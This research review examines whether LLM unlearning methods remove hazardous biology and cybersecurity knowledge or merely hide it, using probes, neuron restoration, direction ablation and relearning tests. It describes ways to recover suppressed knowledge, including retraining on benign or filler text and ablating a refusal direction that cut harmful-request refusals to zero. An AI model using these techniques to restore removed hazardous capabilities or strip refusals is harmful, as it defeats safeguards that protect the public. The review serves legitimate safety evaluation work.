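If a model gives an answer that it couldn't have guessed and that the question didn't supply, the information is in the model. One such answer proves this for that fact, but not for the rest of the subject. A search that finds no such answer is much weaker evidence that the information is gone. Suppose a search misses hidden knowledge 80% of the time and always finds nothing when the knowledge is gone. If the probability of removal was 50% beforehand, a search that finds nothing raises it to only 56%.

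Tests of RMU show that asking in other ways can miss most of the knowledge a model still has. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, the most effective prompt for Llama 3 put worked examples before each question, but the RMU model still scored only 30.4% on the hazardous biology questions it answered, compared with 71.0% for the original model. Jang and colleagues' questions did not recover the knowledge either. But when the 2024 study trained the RMU model further on ordinary web text, which was not chosen to include hazardous biology, its score rose to 72.0%. Deeb and Roger also recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy by retraining, for RMU and every other method they tested.

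## Reading suppressed knowledge inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can look past its answers to the activations behind them. The usual tool is a probe. A researcher runs the suppressed model on a set of questions, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small separate model to predict the correct answers from those numbers. The suppressed model stays as it was. For four-choice questions the simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

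p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns its four scores into probabilities. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that played no part in its training.

A success can count as evidence because of where activations come from. Once the question is fixed, they depend only on the weights θ. If Y is a fact that could have been otherwise, like the founding year in Deeb and Roger's example, then

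I(h, Y) ≤ I(θ, Y)

so the activations can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do. Any such information in h must also be in θ. The reverse doesn't hold, because θ can contain a fact that never appears in h. A probe can therefore miss knowledge that is there, and it can also seem to find knowledge that isn't.

### When the probe supplies the answer

The inequality is about h, but the researcher sees the probe's predictions, which also depend on W and b, learned from correct answers. Testing on separate questions rules out simple memorisation, but the probe can still learn what correct answers in that dataset tend to look like. For instance, a probe could benefit from similarities among TOFU's invented biographies, as Feng and colleagues' model did.

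The activations also encode the question. A model with no knowledge of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti still represents his surname, and a probe could learn to infer Kuwait City from it. Researchers can control for this by training the same kind of probe on a reference model and counting only the difference between the two probes' results.

### Why linear probes find little after RMU

Li and colleagues tested their RMU model with linear probes at successive layers, and the probes did badly. This is weak evidence of removal, because RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their normal values, which could make the probes fail even if the knowledge is still there.

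*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) describes RMU's effect as flooding the residual stream with "junk". The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Later layers may store a fact in their weights but retrieve it only when they receive the right activations. If they receive junk instead, no later activation contains the fact for a probe to find. A simple intervention to clear the junk made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge, though not all. The rest may be gone, or the clearing may have been imperfect.

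A linear probe would probably fail on an RMU model whether or not the knowledge was still in the weights, so its failure is very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### A decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, approach the problem with a theorem and a more powerful probe. The theorem concerns the last step of a language model, where a matrix called the decoder turns the final hidden state R into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises all the scores by the same amount. Softmax cancels a change of that kind, so the output stays the same, and anything that R encodes along v is invisible from outside. Let ε measure how far v is from this ideal. With S for the meaning of the correct answer, Z for the token the model produces and C for the text it has read so far, the theorem gives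 two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here μ_S is the average position of R along v for answers with meaning S, N(μ_S) measures how widely those averages spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise around them. The first bound depends on the layers that produce R, and the second depends on the decoder. If ε is zero, the output adds no information about S, no matter how much R contains.

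This proves that such hiding is possible, but not that any unlearning method does it. The first bound also includes whatever the prompt gives away, such as a telling surname, while the second covers only what the output adds to the prompt. And the proof treats the noise as independent of the prompt, although in the paper's set-up the prompt and the weights completely determine R. It may be wrong to rely on the exact bounds for a real network, but the point about the decoder needs only ordinary linear algebra.

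The researchers then trained what they call generative probes. For each layer, they retrained a copy of the model's decoder to write the answers in free text from that layer's activations. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget-set questions, tested them on the other 20%, and compared each probe's answers with the model's normal output.

On TOFU, nearly all the methods leaked more from the hidden layers than from the output. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles' wording, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. For hazardous biology, the researchers turned the WMDP questions into open ones and had a language model grade the replies. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored nearly zero at the output, but probes still recovered substantial content from their hidden layers. RMU had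 looked more effective than NPO and SimNPO on the multiple-choice test, with 31.2% accuracy against 42.5% and 41.6%, but it leaked more than they did under the generative probes. The poor results of linear probes on RMU were therefore partly due to the type of probe.

It is unclear how much of this the probes learned themselves. A decoder for LLaMA2-7B, the model in the MUSE tests, has about 131 million parameters (32,000 tokens times 4,096 activations), which is a lot for a probe. The question-and-answer part of MUSE-News has only 100 questions, so an 80/20 split leaves 20 for testing. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original, not with a model that never saw the material.

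In their main example, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a third method, SAM, were asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. Each model gave a different wrong year, while probes at a late layer gave the right one, 2005, for all three. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model never trained on the BBC article could have inferred the year from that.

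Better evidence comes from the paper's own unlearning method, PARS, which trains a model so that probes at several layers fail. After a short retraining on part of the MUSE-News forget set, the PARS model's score for word-for-word recall rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method built to resist retraining. Reducing the knowledge that probes could detect also reduced how much returned, so the probes were probably detecting knowledge that was really there. But a low probe reading is weak evidence that PARS itself removed the knowledge, because PARS trains the model to make probes fail, just as a steady MMLU score is weak evidence when the developer has tuned for it.

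### Twenty-three unlearned models, neuron by neuron

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, instead of using trained probes. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is, so they can compare each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that other groups had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

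The detailed figures here come from a Chinese news account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers scored the 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses a letter from A to D, and some checkpoints scored close to 25%. For the other test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. There, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

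A model could achieve "most" of the original model's score without any knowledge of cybersecurity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model got 50% of the questions right, and that for 35% of all the questions the correct answer is the most plausible text. A model could get that 35% right by choosing the most plausible text, which would give it 70% of the original model's score. A reference model would show how large this effect is.

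The neuron experiments are stronger evidence that the knowledge is still there. In several checkpoints, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. Restoring these neurons more likely unblocked facts stored elsewhere than put the facts back into the model. The companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a fact usually depends on many neurons. According to 新智元, for 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete just one fact, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain several facts by themselves.

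When researchers in the same work interfered with neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Losing a fact may look like this, with the model giving a wrong answer that fits the remaining clues. The researchers also found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" whether the answer is a Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Deleting it to remove hacking knowledge could weaken a fact about the Bible, which is a small example of entanglement.

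新智元 describes two ways in which knowledge stayed hidden in the checkpoints. In one, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance in the model's internal computation, much like the junk in RMU. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a response that training has tied to a particular cue. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way.

The other is suppression near the output, which the researchers found after gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. The answer seems to form in the middle layers before the model suppresses it. Some neurons that are active on every kind of text become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active under TAR.

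These mechanisms should affect general skills differently. A disturbance that only cybersecurity text sets off would not affect answers about history or law, so the MMLU score should hold steady. Turning up neurons that respond to all text should do more harm, and TAR was among the methods that Jang and colleagues judged to have damaged general skills. Both a topic-triggered disturbance and clean removal would therefore produce a very low hazardous score with a steady MMLU score.

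The unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT shifted models' activations in a common direction whenever the models read cybersecurity questions, and this shift concealed much of the knowledge that remained. The correct answer came first only 32% to 47% of the time with the shift in place, but 72% to 84% of the time once the researchers cancelled it. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the 14 did not include the checkpoints from these two methods, and the true number of models with hidden knowledge is higher.

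### Checking that any change wouldn't do

Altering a model's activations can change its answers for reasons unrelated to suppressed knowledge, so experiments like these need controls. In an independent experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the experimenter removed a direction linked to the unlearned biology from each model and then, as controls, a matched direction constructed in the same way and several random ones. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

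| Method | Biology score after unlearning | Best score with the direction removed | Share of the loss regained | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% | 62.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% | 65.3% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% | 54.6% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% | 47.3% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed gain | n/a | 54.7% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no confirmed gain | n/a | 24.9% |

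Neither the matched nor the random directions produced significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed flat when the experimenter removed the biology direction. The gains are therefore specific to that direction and don't come from disturbing the model in general or making it better at multiple-choice tests.

The experimenter also tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Only the ILU-RMU model, a variant of RMU, had a clean direction that controlled refusal. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score didn't recover, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, at least, the unlearning had not worked by teaching it to refuse.

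The scores overstate how much usable knowledge came back. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its jump to 56.4% is hard to interpret. For RMU and ILU-RMU, the experimenter read what the models wrote for questions whose answers had changed, and found reasoning that supported the correct answer in only 40% and 47% of cases. Damage from unlearning explains some of this shortfall, since even the answers that had been right all along came with sound reasoning only about 60% of the time.

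The last column helps test whether intact skills suggest that the suppressed knowledge is still there. The two models with the best MMLU scores, RMU and ILU-RMU, both still had recoverable biology knowledge, which fits that idea. But two of the four models with lower scores also had recoverable knowledge, to some degree, and the failure to recover it from the other two doesn't show that it was gone. Six models are too few to establish the likelihood ratio, and none of them is a confirmed case of removal.

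### Measuring knowledge by its geometry

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs neither a trained probe nor an attack. They take a question about, say, Harry Potter, and a version of it with the identifying details taken out. Subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first leaves a difference vector:

Δv = h(question) − h(anonymised question)

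The idea is that the vectors from many questions will point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. One measure of scatter is the mean squared distance between the average vector directions of ten batches of questions, which ranges from 0 to 2.

They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, in ten models that had never been trained on TOFU. The vectors for the TOFU questions were more scattered in all ten models, by an average of 1.2 on that scale. The separation is very clear, but knowledge may not be its only cause. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 of them must cover at least five unrelated people, which alone might cause more scatter. A cleaner test would compare the same TOFU questions before and after training a model on them.

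The measure is much worse at predicting what an attacker could recover after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. For attacks that put helpful examples in the prompt, the correlation between scatter and recovery was −0.51, so more scattered models tended to resist better. If the relationship is roughly bell-shaped, the more scattered of two randomly chosen models would resist better about two times in three. The correlation is less certain than the number of runs suggests, because the 44 or 45 runs share the same few models and subjects.

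The direction of the relationship also depended on the type of attack, so a scattered reading doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. RMU, for example, pushes activations towards a random vector, which we would expect to produce scatter even if the facts were still in the weights.

### How far a reading moves the odds

Suppose a probe finds the knowledge in 60% of models that hide it. It also finds it in 10% of models that have lost it, because probes sometimes learn the answers themselves. Starting from even odds, a positive result raises the probability that a model is hiding the knowledge to 60/70, or 86%. If the false positive rate were 50% instead of 10%, the same result would raise the probability to only 60/110, or 55%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate. Measuring that rate requires reference models known to lack the knowledge,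 which most of the studies here don't have.

With the first set of figures, a negative reading lowers the probability that the model still has the knowledge to 40/130, or 31%. But if the method works by disturbing activations, the probe might detect the knowledge in only 15% of the models that still have it. A negative reading would then leave the probability almost unchanged, at 85/175, or 49%. Negative readings are usually this uninformative when linear probes are used on RMU models, and perhaps with any method that combines a very low hazardous score with a steady MMLU score. Testing such a model requires retraining it, as *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes.

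## Retraining the model to see what comes back

Suppose someone retrains an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, and it starts answering cybersecurity questions correctly again. Its score on those questions looks the same whether the retraining removed whatever was blocking knowledge still in the weights or retaught knowledge that was gone.

In many tests, researchers count the training steps or examples a model needs to regain its old accuracy, and take a small number as a sign that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger point out that the number means little without a baseline, such as how many a model that never knew the answers would need to learn them.

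A recovery test can be very misleading without a baseline from models that never learned the capability. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers retrained without one class, which therefore got 0% of that class right. An earlier recovery test raised their accuracy on the missing class to between 39% and 86%, with an average of 70% over ten classes. The same test gave an average of 59% for classifiers that had unlearned the class by fine-tuning. Without the baseline, that result would have suggested that the unlearned models had kept most of their ability to recognize the class, even though models that had never seen it scored higher on average.

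The obvious remedy is to retrain a reference model in the same way and compare the two. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for models that store facts as links between pairs of things. It retrains the unlearned model and the reference model on the same data, which contains none of the forgotten facts, and counts only how much more the unlearned model recovers. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for image generators. Every unlearned model regained more than the reference model on a dataset of faces, but less on handwritten digits. A model can't retain less about a digit than one never trained on it, so the unlearning had probably left some obstacle to relearning the digits.

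### Facts that retraining cannot teach

WMDP has no reference model. Deeb and Roger avoid needing one by testing the model on facts that the retraining could not have taught it. They use independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. Then they retrain it on T alone and test it on V.

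If the model answers V correctly more often than guessing allows, the answers must have come from its weights. Retraining on T can help only by undoing something that the unlearning did to both groups. This test is a practical way to estimate the mutual information in their definition of removal. It also allows longer retraining than earlier tests did, since extra training on T doesn't reveal the answers to V.

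They used four datasets, each with five splits of 157 questions, four for T and one for V:

- Years asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- MMLU, the general benchmark, serves here as material to forget. The researchers sorted its subjects into ten categories with little in common, and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions that were left after they filtered 3,260 WMDP questions aggressively for overlap.
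- Random Birthdays pairs random names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning.

The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B, and unlearned each dataset with gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact regardless of how it is presented. For the main results, they accepted only settings that lowered retain accuracy by at most 5% of its original value.

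On the three datasets that the model knew from its original training, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back close to where it had started, whichever method they had used. They express this as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

It was at least 88% in every case. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of its lost accuracy. So the published model still held much of the WMDP knowledge it seemed to have almost entirely lost.

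Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran the same kind of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their figures give a worked example. On WMDP-Deduped the model scored 65.6% before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU, and 64.9% after retraining on T. The recovery rate is therefore about

64.9 / 65.6 = 99%

This is only approximate, because the 65.6% comes from an original model that wasn't retrained. On Years, for example, the same model scored 63.2% at the start and 68.3% after gradient difference and retraining, which would be a recovery rate of 108%. Retraining probably makes a model better at the test format as well as undoing the suppression, and dividing by the retrained original's score cancels out the gain from learning the format.

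Guessing also inflates the recovery rate. If the original model scores 60% on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing will still score about 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores removes most of this effect. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% then falls to 79%.

Like RMU, gradient difference had resisted Jang and colleagues' reworded questions, so that resistance was weak evidence of removal.

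### Birthdays that stayed forgotten

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers.

Here Deeb and Roger had a proper control, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. When they retrained it on T, the best accuracy they could get on V was 31.2%. A model that has learned the birthdays gets nearly all of them right, so 31.2% corresponds to a recovery rate of about 32%. The two methods with recovery rates below 35% were therefore close to the result for a model that never knew the birthdays. General skills stayed within 5% of their original level, so this is good evidence that a model can lose some facts without losing much else.

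This result would be weaker evidence if the test were bad at finding hidden birthdays, so Deeb and Roger checked that. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Because the first half hadn't changed, it still had to contain them.

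They also made the hiding as selective as they could. The retain set was other people's random birthdays, so the model had to suppress some birthdays and still give others. It took many attempts to train such a model. The best one got 35% of the forget set and 82% of the retain set right. After retraining on T, its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays rose to 83%.

The test can therefore find hidden facts of this kind, even when the model hides them person by person. If retraining fails to bring facts back, that is stronger evidence of removal than a failed search for the right prompt. Suppose that retraining misses hidden knowledge 20% of the time and never brings back facts that are gone. Starting from even odds, a failure then raises the probability of removal to 83%, compared with 56% for the search that missed hidden knowledge 80% of the time. The 20% is invented, and one artificial model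 isn't enough to estimate the real rate. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because undoing the suppression of one fact would then not bring back the others.

Another reason for caution is that an earlier version of the birthday dataset accidentally listed a few names twice, with different years, and with that version retraining did recover the facts. The researchers found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and once they fixed them, retraining no longer recovered the facts.

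Guo and colleagues' figures are also less encouraging. Their Llama model's accuracy on the birthdays was 99.3% originally, and after unlearning and retraining it was 80.2% with gradient difference and 73.8% with incorrect answers. The unlearning had been weak, leaving accuracy above 60% before retraining. On Zephyr-7B, where both methods had cut accuracy to about a third, retraining raised it to only 46.5% and 47.5%, from an original 96.1%. How much the two methods remove therefore depends on the model and probably on the tuning.

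Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so later training can easily reverse the changes. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which fine-tune a model on new facts and then test whether a method can remove them, will overstate how well unlearning methods work. A method that makes a model forget invented authors may not make it forget virology, because the model learned virology from many documents throughout its original training. The good Forget Quality scores of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO on TOFU are weak support for using these methods on dangerous knowledge.

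### When everything collapses and comes back

If unlearning only hides knowledge because it has to preserve general skills, then sacrificing those skills should allow removal. Deeb and Roger tested this with RMU on the Years dataset by gradually lowering the weight on the retain loss to zero. Even when retain accuracy had fallen to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten events was still high after retraining. Other unlearning runs without a retain loss often gave the same result.

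In this experiment, then, the loss of other capabilities was not a sign that the knowledge had been removed. Deeb and Roger conclude that the need to preserve other skills wasn't what stopped these methods from removing the knowledge, because the methods only hid it even when there was no retain loss.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied such collapses in more detail in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They classify forgetting as catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and as reversible if brief retraining restores performance on the forget set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of 100 requests.

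| Gradient ascent on Yi-6B | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After unlearning, lower learning rate | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| The same model after retraining | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| After unlearning, six times the learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same model after retraining | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The retraining used the forget set itself, so the return to 80.0% could be teaching, revealing or both.

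The retain accuracy is stronger evidence, because it rose by almost 59 points even though nobody retrained the model on the retain set. Retraining on the forget set may have taught the model a little about similar text, but most of the skills that the retain set measures must have survived the collapse. General skills can be suppressed too, so a very low score doesn't show that even those are gone.

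At the higher learning rate, the model could barely answer questions about material it had just trained on. A retraining test can't work on a model that has nearly lost the ability to learn, so we can infer very little about what knowledge remains when such a test fails.

Xu and colleagues found one case that they call seemingly irreversible but not catastrophic. A method that changes only the most influential weights cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also dropped by 14 points, a large loss for a model whose other skills were supposedly intact. The retraining was also mild. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

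*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds two kinds of misleadingly low recovery among 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions had hardly changed during unlearning, so they had nothing to regain. Others regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. The versions made with RMU and a variant of it had changed mainly on the target subject, and they regained 27 and 30 percentage points on WMDP. Low recovery is therefore meaningful only if unlearning clearly lowered the score and the model can still learn other things.

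### What sort of text brings knowledge back

Deeb and Roger retrain on part of the forget set, which an outsider might not have. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead retrained on text that is easier to get and doesn't contain the answers, which they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter material, then made it unlearn that material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After they retrained it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger".

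The retraining text could hardly have supplied that name. Retraining brought it back in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues reported similar recoveries after retraining on text that shared little information with the test questions.

Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge. They retrained models on general paragraphs from public articles, after checking that none directly answered the test questions. Another language model then graded free-text answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent. Retraining raised its average to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning.

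This is weaker evidence than the Hermione result. The unlearned model wrote badly garbled text, so some of the rise may be fluency coming back, and a grader may reward a fluent answer on the right topic even if the details are wrong. The result also depended on the form of the question. After RMU, retraining restored performance on multiple-choice questions but did not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

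A small experiment with first names was designed to show why benign relearning works. A model memorised long lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. It was then retrained on lists that stopped at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", which appeared nowhere in the retraining text. The unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them. After the longest retraining, the pair came back in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once.

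Retraining text may not need to be about the forgotten topic. The BLUR benchmark appeared to show that it must be, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the comparison. BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models got more training than others, and it measured recovery at a fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during retraining. With equal training on each set and the best result taken from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

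They then compared topic with sentence structure on TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test asked for their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. Another asked for full names in the same form of words, but for different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. They also brought back far more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the right authors recovered nothing, while similarly worded questions about the wrong authors soon restored the names.

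The researchers ran a control that many studies lack, giving both retraining sets to a model that had never trained on the ten authors. That model produced none of the names at any stage, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned models' weights.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock wording of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and affected the names less. Retraining on the same wording restores the opening, and the model then produces the name. This resembles the finding that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

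It also helps explain why ordinary web text restored an RMU model's hazardous biology score in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* If filler text can undo suppression, the model could have recovered its score without learning any biology from the web text. Deeb and Roger's T and V questions share a format, which may be part of why training on T works so well, but the format can't supply the correct year for a V question.

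Retraining on unrelated text doesn't always restore forgotten knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that it failed for methods that, like RMU, redirect activations. But samples related to one of WMDP's subjects restored knowledge of the other. A model can't learn computer security from biology text, so this too points to a shared block on both subjects. A benign retraining test may therefore fail only because it used the wrong text.

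Yoon, Hong and colleagues also propose a remedy: rephrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased set, retraining did not bring the names back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. On the retain set, the word overlap between its answers and the right answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 without the rephrasing. But the retraining questions were the same as before, and their similarity to the new forget set was only 0.22. Retraining may have failed because the questions no longer matched what the model had learned to suppress. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would be a fairer test.

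### Newer methods under the same test

Several groups have since used Deeb and Roger's split to test unlearning methods designed to withstand retraining. Guo and colleagues' method, KUnBR, takes the blocks of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set, puts them back into the original model and unlearns them there. This is meant to prevent the suppression from coming only from a few other layers. On WMDP-Deduped, a Llama model scored 38.8% after KUnBR and retraining, compared with 64.9% after RMU and retraining. After subtracting correct guesses, about a third of the original accuracy had returned with KUnBR.

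The result depends on tuning. On Years, accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0%, depending on the number of blocks used. The 15.2% is no better a result than the 25% expected from guessing, since a model that scores well below chance may be using retained knowledge to avoid the right answer.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives the clearest comparison between recovery and general skills. It starts from RMU and from MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original direction. To each it adds one or both of two refinements. CIR removes the most common directions from the training updates, and the paper's own method, MCU, keeps the unlearning loss away from the directions in which activations vary most. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions:

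| Method | MMLU after unlearning | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | n/a |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
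| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The models with the best MMLU scores regained the least when retrained, the opposite of what we would expect if intact skills were a sign of hidden knowledge. The four models with MMLU scores above 64% ended between 31.6% and 50.5% on cybersecurity, and the four with lower scores all ended at 52.0% or more. The biology results divide in the same way. The eight models are closely related versions, so this is not a broad survey of unlearning methods. The paper also tested Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and on both, MCU reduced how much retraining recovered while preserving MMLU scores.

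Whether the best version has removed the knowledge is harder to say. Its 31.6% is about what the ignorant model scored on the birthdays, and on biology it ended at 26.4%, barely above guessing. But the paper's own theory explains the resistance partly by how slowly retraining reverses a change. Along direction k, the share of the change that retraining undoes is roughly

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r)

where σ_k² is how much activations vary in that direction, T_r is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Where activations vary a lot, a few steps undo most of the change. Where they vary little, the change could last through any retraining of practical length, even if the original facts were still in the weights. The paper adds an argument that retraining can't reliably rebuild these directions however long it runs. That would make the knowledge hard to recover by this route without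 showing that it has left the weights.

The split into T and V also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger filtered out WMDP questions that tested a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, because practice on some of them would help with the rest. They note that it would be hard to divide the ability to program into independent halves. For a skill like finding flaws in software, retraining can still show how little training it takes to restore the ability, but we need to compare the result with a model that never had the ability to judge whether retraining revealed it or taught it.

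## Experiments on models known to be hiding something

A test can miss hidden knowledge (a false negative) or report knowledge that isn't there (a false positive). To measure how often each error happens, researchers need models that someone deliberately built to have or lack the knowledge. For example, Deeb and Roger built a model with birthdays hidden in half of its layers.

They also need a lot of them. If a test misses a hidden capability with probability m, it catches all of n independently built hiding models with probability

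(1 − m)ⁿ

A test that misses 77% of hiding models would catch two out of two about once in 19 tries, so two successes are weak evidence of a low miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 5%, the test would have to catch 59 out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That result would apply only to the kind of hiding those models used.

### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with very small models whose skills they had chosen. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count certain letters, mostly "a", in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

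Models that had seen little of "b" in their original training tended to learn this shortcut, and they failed on strings that broke the pattern. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made these models count "a" again. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from their activations. The researchers call the added part a wrapper. If f is the old skill, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small correction to the result, so the network still computes f even though the output no longer shows it.

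Retraining brought the old skill back. Models that had practised counting "b" in their original training relearned to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had learned the shortcut took about 3,000. A control model that had only ever learned to count "b" took 4,500 steps to learn to count "a", and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The shortcut models best fit the idea of a wrapper, and their hidden skill saved about a third of the training.

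A second experiment comes closer to unlearning. The researchers trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Two of the six resulting models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a control that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, these two had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps, they were at 75% and 81%, and the control was at 81%. Someone who looked only at the end of retraining would have seen no sign that these two models had started with the skill.

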